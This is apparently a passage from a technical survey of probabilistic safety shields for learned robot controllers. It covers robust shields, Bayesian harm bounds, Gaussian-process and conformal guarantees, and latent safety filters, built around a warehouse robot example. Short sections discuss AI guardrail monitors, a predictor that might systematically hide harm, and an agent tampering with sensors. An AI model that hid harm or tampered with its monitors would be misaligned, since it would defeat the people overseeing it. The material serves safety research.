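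A shield built on point estimates uses the observed frequency of each transition as its true probability. Suppose a move has a 5 per cent chance of causing a collision and the rule allows at most 2 per cent. In 20 trials, the move causes no collision with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In that case the estimated risk is zero, so the shield permits the move. If the warehouse has 50 such moves, each tried 20 times, the shield will permit about 18 of them.

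The model will overestimate the risk of other moves, but the shield blocks those, so these errors don't compensate for the first kind. If the model uses a range for each risk instead of a single estimate, 20 trials without a collision show only that the risk is below 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence for this one move. A shield that uses the upper end of the range blocks the move until the engineers have more data.

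### Small errors over many steps

Small errors in a model's predictions for each step can accumulate into a large error over many steps. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the true probability that a person steps out is 0.10 and the model's estimate is 0.09, the distance is 0.01. If the distance is at most 0.01 at every step, the model's predicted probability of an event over 50 steps can be off by as much as 39.5 percentage points.

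The proof uses a method called coupling, in which the real warehouse and the model run side by side from the same state, with the same policy, so that the robot takes the same action in both. In the warehouse, the person stays with probability 0.90 and steps out with probability 0.10. In the model, these probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09. The two distributions have 0.90 in common for staying and 0.09 for stepping out, or 0.99 in total. The two next states can therefore be drawn together so that they agree with probability 0.99, while each still follows its own distribution.

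As long as the two runs agree, the same argument applies to the next step. They agree for all 50 steps with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605. When they do, a collision within those steps occurs in both runs or in neither. The two collision probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − 0.605 = 0.395.

Errors can add up to this much. Suppose the wheels slip in 1 per cent of steps, every slip causes a collision, and the model leaves out slipping. Over 50 steps (12.5 seconds), the model then predicts no risk of collision, while the true risk is 39.5 per cent.

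To predict 50 steps to within 1 percentage point, the engineers would need an error of at most 0.02 percentage points in each step. Estimating a probability near 0.1 to within 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,500 trials, and estimating it to within 0.0002 takes about 8.6 million.

The bound is often pessimistic because the outcome of many journeys is decided early. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the coupling argument but multiply the error per step by the expected number of steps until the robot has either broken the rule or reached a part of the model where it can no longer break it. A robot that parks after every delivery therefore accumulates less error than one that drives all day.

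### A shield for the worst case within the ranges

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues takes this accumulation into account by assuming the worst at every step. For each state s, it uses a number β(s), an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state if the controller acts as safely as possible and the true probabilities are the most harmful ones in the ranges. In a bad state, β is 1. For any other state, the exact value satisfies

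β(s) = min over a of [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) β(s′) ].

The right-hand side is the worst-case Bellman operator. For each action, it finds the distribution μ that gives the most dangerous next states as much probability as the ranges permit. It then picks the action whose worst case is least bad. A computer starts with a rough β and applies the operator repeatedly. The solution doesn't have to be exact, because any β that the operator does not increase in any state is a valid upper bound.

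Suppose the robot's next move is to continue past the person at the shelf. If the person steps out, the subsequent risk is 0.2, and if not, it is zero. With the point estimate of 0.1 for the probability that the person steps out, the risk of the move is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. With the upper end of the range, it is 0.176 × 0.2 = 0.035. A shield with 0.03 of allowed risk remaining would permit the move if it used the point estimate and block it if it used the upper end.

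The violation budget is the probability of breaking the rule that is still allowed. It starts at p, the probability that the engineers accept for the whole run. The controller proposes an action, or a random choice between several, along with a budget for each possible next state. No state may receive less than its β. The shield permits the proposal if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the ranges, is no larger than the current one. With a budget of 0.05, the robot may continue past the person, but it has to assign a budget of 0.2 to the case where the person steps out. That leaves about 0.018 for the other case.

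This limits the risk of the whole run because the expected budget never rises. The budget is always 1 in a bad state, since β is 1 there, so the probability of reaching a bad state can't exceed the starting budget p.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that the shield is sound, meaning that every policy it permits keeps the probability of a violation at or below p, for all probabilities within the ranges. A permitted choice always remains as well. They also proved that the shield is close to optimal. For every policy that is safe throughout the ranges, it permits one that earns nearly as much reward. If the total reward always lies between −B and B, the loss is at most 2Bε, with

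ε = d / (d + p − β(s₀)),

where s₀ is the initial state and d is the largest gap between β and the exact solution of the equation. With the exact solution, nothing is lost. The result requires β(s₀) to be below p. If the shield works with simplified states, each simplified history must also correspond to only one detailed history.

These two results are consistent with the theorem of Heck and colleagues that no shield can both guarantee a bound and leave every safe policy unchanged, because the controller now has to declare its plans. In the example with two junctions and a bound of 0.5, it can assign a budget of 1 to the left junction and 0 to the right, or the other way round. This choice determines at which junction the shield permits driving on.

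If the ranges contain the true probabilities, soundness carries over to the real environment, but the result about rewards becomes much weaker. For undiscounted rewards, the loss depends on the expected number of steps until the outcome is decided, and the paper's general formula for this number grows exponentially with the number of states. For the grid with 225 cells, it exceeds 10³⁶⁰. The bound therefore gives almost no information about the reward at realistic sample sizes, although the shield remains safe. A second version of the bound, for discounted rewards, which count less the later they come, does not depend on this number.

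### Tests against a shield built on point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in two versions each of three small simulated environments.

| Environment | Task | Rule and required probability | States the shield uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Keep a data buffer from running empty | Use the fast setting at most 50 times in 100 steps (0.5) | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, variant | The same | Keep a danger level, which the fast setting tends to raise, at 20 or below (0.5) | 2,222 |
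| Grid with bombs | Reach coloured goals, although one move in ten slips | Never enter a cell with a bomb (0.5) | 225 |
| Grid with bombs, variant | The same | After a bomb, reach a medic within 10 steps and stay for one more (0.99) | 4,950 |
| Pacman | Collect coins | Never meet the ghost (0.95) | 4,624 |
| Slippery Pacman | The same, although one move in ten goes wrong | Never meet the ghost (0.5) | 4,624 |

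The shield can ignore whatever doesn't affect safety. Pacman's 28 free cells allow up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but the shield records only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost.

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples of each state-action pair and an overall confidence level of 95 per cent. They compared shields that were given the set of possible transitions, shields that used an assumed minimum probability, a shield built on point estimates, and one built on the true probabilities.

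With few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the rule, as in slippery Pacman. Wherever the robust shields could be built, they met the required probability. They earned less reward than the shield with full knowledge at first, but came close to it as the samples increased. The shield built on point estimates often earned more, for example in Pacman, but it frequently broke the required limit with small and moderate samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plot the violation rates without a table of figures.

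The measured rates are weak evidence for the robust shields, so the case for these shields depends on the theorem. Each evaluation consisted of 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. Even if all 45 episodes had no violation, the upper bound on the risk at 95 per cent confidence would be 6.4 per cent, which is above the 5 per cent limit in Pacman.

All the samples came from a simulator that could start in any state and try any action, however dangerous. Engineers can't do this in a warehouse with people in it. Sampling from a simulator gives them ranges for the simulator's probabilities, but they still have to show that the warehouse behaves like the simulator.

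### The harm probability and the confidence

A guarantee of this kind contains two numbers that are easy to confuse. Suppose the supplier of the warehouse shield states that the probability of a collision is at most 0.1 per cent per shift, with 99 per cent confidence. The 0.1 per cent applies to every shift, while the 99 per cent applies to the data set that the supplier collected only once and used to calculate the ranges.

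If the ranges are right, 100 robots working 250 shifts each per year will have at most 25 collisions a year on average. If the ranges are wrong, the guarantee doesn't apply to any shift of any robot. Buying more robots doesn't spread this risk, because they all use the same shield. Averaged over the data sets the supplier might have collected, the chance of a collision in one shift is at most about 1.1 per cent, but this figure doesn't show that the failures would be correlated across robots.

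Strictly speaking, the 99 per cent describes the method, not this particular set of ranges. If 100 suppliers each collected their own data in the same way, on average at most one would get a range wrong. Anyone judging such a claim should ask for both numbers, and should expect a higher confidence where many machines depend on one data set. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra trials, because the number needed grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent for the 1,000 pairs takes 40 per cent more trials.

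### What the ranges take for granted

The calculation assumes that the engineers know which state the robot is in and that this state contains everything relevant. Suppose that experienced staff step out in 2 per cent of cases and trainees in 40 per cent, but the model has only one state for "person at the end of the shelf". The estimate might settle at 10 per cent. More data narrows the range around this figure, although it is wrong for both groups, and a shift with many trainees is much more dangerous than the model predicts. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let a shield merge two states only if they have the same labels, the same available actions and the same possible probabilities for what comes next.

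The bound also assumes correct labels, since an unrecorded collision counts as a successful trial. If the bumper sensor detects only half of all collisions, 4,603 trials without a recorded collision support a bound of 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1.

Finally, the probabilities must stay the same between data collection and use. New shelves that block people's view can make every range out of date, and the calculation would not show this.

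### Learning the risk without learning the model

Some shields avoid estimating transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, train a neural network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest future penalty that can follow each action. Engineers assign these penalties to unsafe events. The controller again has a budget and divides it among its actions. If the budget covers the proposal, the shield leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with just enough weight to stay within the budget. If even the safest action seems to exceed the budget, the shield takes it anyway.

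Their safety theorem bounds the expected cost of a run by

x₀ + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where x₀ is the starting budget, Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ, slightly below 1, is the factor by which later costs count less. The second term can be large. With γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, which is as much as the entire cost limit in four of the paper's six test tasks.

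Testing the critic on samples cannot measure Δ, because the critic's largest error may occur in a state that the samples don't include. The paper mentions several results showing that the error shrinks to zero, but the one for tables of values requires the learner to try every action in every state often enough, including the dangerous ones. The bound also limits the average cost, not the probability of a collision. The theorem about optimal reward covers only deterministic environments, although the safety theorem allows for chance.

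In the experiments, simulated robots had to run below a speed limit, circle inside a boundary or reach a goal while avoiding hazards. ProSh kept its cost within the limit throughout training in the two running tasks and after a few steps in the two circling tasks. In the goal tasks, its average cost stayed around or below the limit, but individual training runs could exceed it. This compares well with most of the other methods, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit holds during training.

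*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies a critic to whole manoeuvres, called options, such as "drive to the next junction". Logical rules give the probability that each step is safe, and the critic learns from experience to estimate the probability that every step of the option will be safe. The paper's theorem shows that this second probability is well defined and that repeated calculation converges to it, but it doesn't bound the error of a critic that learns from samples.

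Their shield also multiplies the controller's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results, so it blocks an option completely only if the critic gives it no chance of being safe. If the controller gives a probability of 0.9 to an option with a safety of 0.5, and 0.1 to one with a safety of 0.99, the shielded controller will still choose the more dangerous option 82 per cent of the time. In a simulated city, the shield reduced violations during training by 87 per cent compared with the same learner without a shield, and to almost none when the critic had learned beforehand. Those tests assumed correct rules and sensors without noise. The method is useful for making training safer, but it doesn't support a safety claim about the finished robot.

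In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) do not rely on the learned model to prove safety. Dyna-Q is a learning method that trains both in an environment and on a model of it. Their shield uses two models. Engineers supply the first, which lists every possible transition, and a controller that provably stays safe in that model. The shield uses the second, learned model only to choose among actions already shown to be safe in the first.

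When the preferred policy could become unsafe within the next few steps, the shield simulates possible continuations in the learned model, replaces every unsafe action in them, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward after these replacements. An error in the learned model can make the robot take a detour, but it can't cause a safety violation. The proof is short because it assumes that the supplied model omits no transition, which is the hard part to ensure.

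Where they can, the warehouse engineers should use the learned model of where people tend to walk only to help the robot choose a quick route. They should decide which moves are permitted using the braking calculation, which assumes that a person is running. They need the confidence ranges only where that assumption is so cautious that it would stop the robot from moving at all.

### Averaging over theories, or taking the most cautious

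The ranges treat each state and action separately, so what the robot learns at one shelf doesn't narrow the ranges at the next. A Bayesian method can transfer knowledge between shelves because it works with theories of the whole environment. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is true.

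The method starts with a list of theories and a prior probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability that the theory gave to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. Suppose the engineers have three theories about people in the warehouse.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of a collision if the robot goes on |
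|---|---|---|
| People walk | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| People sometimes run | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| People step in front of the robot on purpose | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The posterior-weighted average risk is 0.85 per cent, so a governor that compared this average with a limit of 1 per cent would permit the move. But the true risk is 2 per cent if the second theory is right and 30 per cent if the third is.

Bengio and colleagues instead use the most cautious theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The governor then uses the highest risk given by any remaining theory. With α = 0.05, the second theory stays because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but the third is dropped because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The governor therefore uses a risk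 of 2 per cent and blocks the move. With α = 0.01, the third theory also stays, and the risk becomes 30 per cent.

They proved that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds this figure. Because the true theory generated the data, 1 divided by its posterior probability doesn't rise on average as data comes in. This quantity therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever growing to 100 times its starting value. By the same reasoning, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior with probability at least 1 − δ, which keeps the theory in the set.

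The guarantee holds at every moment and for every action, so the engineers don't have to fix the number of observations in advance. It also holds when the robot's changing behaviour influences what the robot observes. For independent samples from a fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues have a simpler bound, which uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and risk. This bound becomes valid after enough data, but the theorem doesn't give the amount needed.

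The most demanding assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior. Nobody knows how large that prior is, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough. If the list contains a million equally likely theories, 95 per cent confidence requires an α below 1 in 20 million. With an α that small, the set may keep some theory that predicts disaster for almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determines which features raise an arm's average payout, and each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

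With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it behaved much like a guardrail that uses the average risk. At the larger values of α, the estimate still exceeded the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mainly for arms that were fairly safe. For arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, the estimate was usually too low. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α exceeds about 0.001.

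Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted risks of up to 10 per cent per action. Over 25 steps, such risks can compound to a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

Even with correct labels, no amount of data collected while the sensors work can distinguish a theory that predicts when harm occurs from one that predicts when the sensors record it, because the two make identical predictions. Bengio and colleagues point out that the set keeps both theories if α is small enough. The governor can then block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm. They leave open how to calculate the posterior for realistic theories, how to limit excessive caution, and how to prevent the agent from finding loopholes in an approximate risk estimate.

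Researchers later tried to turn the idea into a working system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a predictor that would estimate the probability of harm from another AI system's proposed action and reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. It could also reject questions with a nearly impossible premise, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero.

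*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training could produce a predictor that systematically hides harm. The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, it would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, provided that these patterns of underestimation are rare among the networks from which training starts and that training doesn't favour them by accident.

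This result addresses a different risk than confidence ranges do. It measures safety against the posterior, which contains only what the data and the prior support, and it explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data. If the predictor's data contained no children, its posterior could give a high probability that the aisle is safe while a child stands behind the shelf.

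## Neural world models, images and continuous states

Confidence ranges for transition probabilities work only if the model has a finite list of states and the engineers can try each action in each state many times. Eight numbers describe the warehouse robot's position, speed and direction and the position and velocity of one person. Dividing each number's range into only 20 steps gives 25.6 billion states. A greyscale camera image of 96 by 96 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²²¹⁹⁴ possible versions, so the robot will practically never see the same one twice.

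Methods for such systems replace repeated visits with an assumption that connects the states the robot has visited to those it hasn't. Judging a claim about one of these methods requires finding that assumption and checking whether the guarantee covers the real robot or only a model of it.

### Error bands from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It predicts values at untested points from measurements at tested ones, and gives each prediction a standard deviation that grows with distance from the data.

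Suppose the engineers want to know by how much the robot overshoots the calculated braking distance. Before any test, they expect an overshoot of about zero at every speed, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. They also assume that the overshoots at speeds v and v′ have the correlation

ρ = exp(−(v − v′)² / 2ℓ²),

where the length scale ℓ is 0.5 metres per second. They then run one test at 1.5 metres per second and measure an overshoot of 4 centimetres. If the measurement has no noise, the process predicts an overshoot of 4ρ at any other speed, with a standard deviation of 20√(1 − ρ²).

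| Speed (metres a second) | Correlation with the test | Predicted overshoot (cm) | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.98 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.61 | 2.4 | 15.9 |
| 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

With a length scale of 0.5 metres per second, the error band of two standard deviations at 2 metres per second runs from −29 to 34 centimetres. With a length scale of 2 metres per second, the same test would give a band from −6 to 14 centimetres. The width depends heavily on how smooth the engineers assume the braking to be. They usually fit the length scale to their data, but no length scale can account for conditions that the tests didn't include, such as an oil spill.

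### A shield that checks the way back

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield from such bands for machines whose exact dynamics are unknown. Engineers must supply a simple backup controller and an invariant set, a region the machine never leaves under that controller. The shield learns the machine's dynamics from experience, using one Gaussian process for each state variable.

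For each proposed action, the shield predicts what happens if the machine takes that action once and then follows the backup controller for N steps. It carries the uncertainty of each prediction into the next and computes an ellipsoid around each predicted state, whose size reflects the accumulated uncertainty. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies within the safe region and the last one lies within the invariant set. Otherwise the backup controller acts. Sha's decision logic makes the same check with dynamics known in advance.

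The probability of a violation during a run of the real system is at most the sum of the risks allowed at each step, and this bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the learned model. The guarantee assumes that the backup controller keeps the machine inside the invariant set, that the dynamics are smooth, and that the true distribution of future states is close to normal. It also assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that the true next state stays within a fixed multiple of the predicted uncertainty.

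The last assumption is hard to check in the tail of the distribution, where it matters most. A risk of 1 in 100 million per decision corresponds to a distance of 5.6 standard deviations from the mean. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the predictions in most of the test environments are broadly normal, but a good fit in the middle of a distribution is little evidence about events that far out.

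Goodall and Belardinelli take the radius of the ellipsoids from the one-dimensional normal distribution, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for an allowed risk of 1 in 10,000. That is right for a single flat boundary, such as a wall, because only errors towards the wall matter. But an ellipsoid of this radius misses the true state about 1 time in 1,000 for a two-dimensional state, and about 8 times in 1,000 for a four-dimensional one. Engineers should use a larger radius if the safe region has several boundaries or the shield has to be right at all N steps.

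Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield in ten simulated environments, with five training runs in most comparisons. At the end of training, the shielded controller had a measured safety probability of 1 in all ten, while the theoretical lower bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. It earned the highest reward of any method that never broke the rule in seven of the ten. But violations occurred early in training, when the Gaussian processes had too little data to be well calibrated. The warehouse engineers would therefore have to collect their first data with nobody in the aisles.

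The hardest test was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose state has 11 numbers. The shield overrode the learned controller at every step, and the robot stayed upright but earned only the 1,000 points available for doing so. The researchers attribute such results to the small size of the invariant sets that engineers can verify for complicated machines. The backup controller also came from an approximation of the simulator's dynamics, and engineers with a new machine might not have a simulator.

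### Learning the backup controller too

*RECREG* (2026), by the same researchers, keeps the idea of recovery but no longer requires engineers to supply the backup controller. Its method learns one policy for the task and another that minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. The second takes over whenever the first proposes an action that is too risky. The rule can be any safety property that an automaton can track, such as the three-cycle stop.

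*RECREG* doesn't use Gaussian processes. If the transition probabilities are unknown, one version of the method estimates them by counting, and the theorem for this version shows why counting can't cope with continuous states. It guarantees the bound on risk for the real environment if the learner visits every state-action pair a number of times that grows in proportion to

(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ).

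Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps within which any danger must show up, ε′ is the tolerated error in the risk, and δ is the probability that the result fails. With 10,000 states, four actions, ten steps, and 0.01 for both ε′ and δ, each state-action pair must be visited about 150 billion times, ignoring a constant factor. Doubling the number of states roughly quadruples the total number of visits across all pairs.

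The method reached the required safety level in almost all of the simulated grid worlds and similar small environments. Most of the exceptions had more states, as the formula would suggest. When Goodall and Belardinelli gave the method the true probabilities, it also scored higher than ProbShield, a shield that divides a risk budget among the possible next states. In a grid with bombs, for example, it scored 26.3 and ProbShield scored 19.0.

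For images, they replace the table with DreamerV3, a neural world model, and estimate the risk by simulating runs inside it. The guarantee then applies only to the model, unless someone can show that the model is accurate enough in every state. They tested this version on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. It earned more reward than the methods they compared it with and rarely broke the rules. But following one of the two rules is nearly the same as playing well, so an unshielded learner seldom broke that rule either.

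### Pushing a set of states through a network

A Gaussian process of this kind treats two inputs as similar if their numbers are close, so it works poorly on raw images. A flickering lamp changes every pixel, so it can alter the input more than the appearance of a child far down the aisle, which changes only a few.

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a network, the world model, to generate the camera image from the physical state. The world model replaces the camera in a calculation that starts with a small range of positions and speeds and follows the whole set of states at once. In each round, the world model turns the set of states into a set of images, the controller turns the images into a set of commands, and the known equations of motion turn the commands into the set of possible next states. After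 20 rounds, the result is the set of states the machine can reach from the starting range. If this set lies entirely within the goal, every start in the range succeeds in the model.

The difficulty is keeping these sets from growing too large. Suppose one unit in a network holds x, another holds −x, and x lies between 0 and 1. A method that stores only each unit's range gives a range of −1 to 1 for their sum, although the sum is always 0. Geng and colleagues use Star sets, which describe every number in a layer as a linear combination of the same few variables, so x and −x cancel.

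Linear layers transform a Star set exactly, but a ReLU has a corner. If its input x lies between −1 and 3, the method replaces its output y with the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 0.75(x + 1).

The triangle contains every output that the ReLU can produce and some that it can't, such as y = 0.75 when x = 0. The computed set may therefore be too large but never leaves out a state that the model can reach.

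Earlier image generators took random numbers as an extra input so they could produce several images for one state. Nobody knows what range these numbers should have in a proof, and a wide range makes the sets grow quickly. Geng and colleagues leave out the random numbers, so each state always gives one image. This suits the simulated tasks in their tests. In a warehouse, dust and daylight change the image even while the robot stands still, so the state would have to include them.

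The network was trained on 10,000 pairs of states and images for each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill and controlling a pendulum. Training penalised differences between the real and generated images, and between the controller's responses to them. Small errors in a generated image do no harm if the controller responds as it would to the real image.

The reachability calculation is a proof about the world model. Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to extend it to the system with the real camera.

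### Conformal prediction with 199 runs

Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into a margin for the next prediction. It assumes nothing about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution. Suppose the warehouse engineers have a network that predicts the gap between the robot and the nearest person over the next five seconds, and they want a margin at least as large as the network's error in 95 per cent of runs.

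1. They stop changing the network, the planner and the governor, and decide how to measure an error. In each five-second run, the error is the largest amount by which the network overestimates the gap at any of the 20 decisions. Underestimates can't make a dangerous move look safe, so they count as zero.
2. They pick 199 moments at random from normal operation, far enough apart to be independent, and record the error of the run that begins at each.
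3. They sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest.
4. They calculate the rank (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190, rounding up if necessary, and take the 190th smallest error as the margin. Suppose it is 0.31 metres.
5. The governor subtracts 0.31 metres from every gap that the network predicts.

The justification is a counting argument. The next run comes from the same process as the other 199, so its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 errors. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the ten largest, which has probability 10/200, or 5 per cent.

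The argument holds even for a poor network, because large errors produce a large margin. Recording only one error per run matters because errors at successive decisions resemble each other and are not independent. For 95 per cent coverage, the method needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error. With 18 runs the formula gives rank 19, which doesn't exist, so the method provides no finite margin.

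### What the 95 per cent covers

An eight-hour shift contains 5,760 five-second runs. If the margin is too small in 5 per cent of them, that is an average of 288 runs per shift. Few of these would end in a collision, because an overestimated gap is harmless when nobody is near, but the guarantee does not bound the number that would.

The 95 per cent is also an average over the sets of 199 runs that the engineers might have collected. The margin from any one set usually covers between about 92 and 98 per cent of future runs. A PAC guarantee has separate figures for confidence and the probability of harm, while conformal prediction combines them into one. Engineers who want separate figures can set the margin at a higher rank, such as the 196th smallest of the 199 errors, which covers at least 95 per cent of future runs with 99 per cent confidence.

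The guarantee also does not hold for each state separately. Suppose 4 per cent of the runs cross the loading ramp, where the network has seen few examples. The margin could be too small in all of those runs while the overall coverage was still 96 per cent. The engineers can collect 199 runs on the ramp and calculate a separate margin for it, but they can do this only for a handful of places, not for every state the robot might be in.

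The guarantee also stops holding when the runs change, for instance because the engineers retrain the planner. The governor itself changes the runs, because the robot stops earlier once the governor subtracts 0.31 metres. If the engineers calculate a new margin from these runs, it changes the behaviour again. They can avoid this repeated change by fixing a margin first and then testing the complete system on fresh runs. The share of fresh runs that exceed the margin is then an ordinary estimate of how often it fails.

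Predictions can drift away from the calibration data even if the warehouse stays the same. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) forecast camera images and pass them to a second network that estimates whether the vehicle will be safe. Over a long forecast, small errors add up until the images no longer resemble the second network's training data, and its estimates become unreliable. Mao and colleagues adapt this network during operation without new labels, and they report fewer false positives as a result. But adapting changes the network that the engineers calibrated, so the counting argument needs fresh runs after each change.

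### What the margin costs

Geng and colleagues define the error of a run as the largest distance between the real state and the world model's state during its 20 steps. They widen the final reachable set by the 95 per cent margin and check whether it still fits inside the goal. This check is enough for a goal at the end of a run, but the warehouse engineers would have to widen the set at every step to verify a rule against collisions.

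The researchers divided each task's starting states into 3,600 to 6,400 cells. They ran the system 100 times from each cell, using the simulated camera itself, and counted the cell as successful if every run reached the goal. The table shows the share of successful cells that the method could confirm.

| Task | Goal | Margin | Confirmed without the margin | Confirmed with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
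| Pole on a cart | Angle within 0.209 radians (12 degrees) | 0.093 | 85% | 13% |
| Car on a hill | Position at least 0.5 | 0.022 | 96% | 94% |
| Pendulum | Angle within 0.15 radians | 0.049 | 93% | 65% |

The method confirmed no unsuccessful cell in any task, with or without the margin. Only the figures with the margin are guaranteed for the real system; the others describe the world model and are supported by tests on the real system. In the pole task, few cells remain because the margin takes up almost half of the permitted angle.

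Even this guarantee is an average over starts, because Geng and colleagues report a single margin for each task. If that margin is too small for 5 per cent of the starts in the pole task, those starts could fill 180 of the 3,600 cells, including cells the method has confirmed. A guarantee for one cell would need calibration runs from that cell.

The proof and the margin apply only to one particular controller, so both have to be redone if the controller is retrained. The calculations took 1.5 to 3.5 hours on 64 processor cores, so a governor can't run them between two decisions. In the warehouse, they would be more useful for checking a camera-based fallback, which changes rarely, than for checking the planner.

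The earlier *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Dutta and Ruchkin, 2023) avoids generating images. It approximates the camera-based controller with small networks that read the state directly, computes reachable sets with these networks, and widens the sets by a conformal margin. The margin can cover the difference between the original and approximate systems' paths or between their commands.

### A correct label on the wrong state

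Other methods keep the images but compress them. An encoder network turns each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that the network has learned to use as its internal description of the scene. A second network predicts the next latent state for each action, and a classifier labels latent states as safe or as failures. A latent safety filter computes from these a value

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) ),

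where ℓ(z) is the label of latent state z, positive for safe and negative for failure, and z′ is the predicted next state after action a. A positive V means that some sequence of actions avoids every failure in the model. The states with positive V are the model's version of the set W, from which the robot can stay safe forever.

Suppose a person is standing one metre in front of the warehouse robot and the planner proposes "go on". The training data contains no collisions, so the network has no latent state for one and instead predicts something familiar, an empty aisle. The classifier correctly labels the empty aisle as safe, and V is correctly positive there, because the robot could stay safe forever in an empty aisle. The selection program compares V with its threshold and permits the move, as its rule requires, and the robot hits the person.

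Every step after the prediction was correct for the predicted state, but the robot would never reach that state. A model checker would find no fault in the selection program, even though premise 2, that no unsafe move looks safe, is false.

The encoder can cause a similar failure. If it maps a crouching child and a crate to the same latent state, no label can be right for both. Training the classifier further wouldn't help, because the encoder has already discarded the information needed to tell them apart.

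Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, demonstrate the first kind of failure with a simulated car that must stay out of two areas. The training data had no examples of the car entering one of them. When the world model simulated a drive into that area, the car suddenly appeared in a safe place outside it, and a filter built on the model accepted the drive.

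### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state. The networks tend to agree on familiar transitions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, whatever its label. The filter therefore steers away from both known dangers and situations the model can't predict.

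Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on runs that resemble the training data. This guarantees that in most such runs, nearly all transitions stay below the threshold, which limits false alarms. It does not bound how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger, because the calibration data contains none. They acknowledge that they have an assurance for one component but not for the whole system. Their method also assumes that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs the view.

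The choice of threshold strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter recognises. In a test where the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures, the calibrated filter recognised 95 per cent of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43 per cent.

In a larger simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 successful and failed attempts, then ran each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

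| Filter | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded | Actions the filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar predictions | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |

They also tested the filter on a real arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, the new filter prevented more collapses than the one limited to recorded failures. These improvements are useful, but the only evidence for them comes from tests. A governor that let one attempt in five fail would not be acceptable near people.

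### Barrier functions on a latent state

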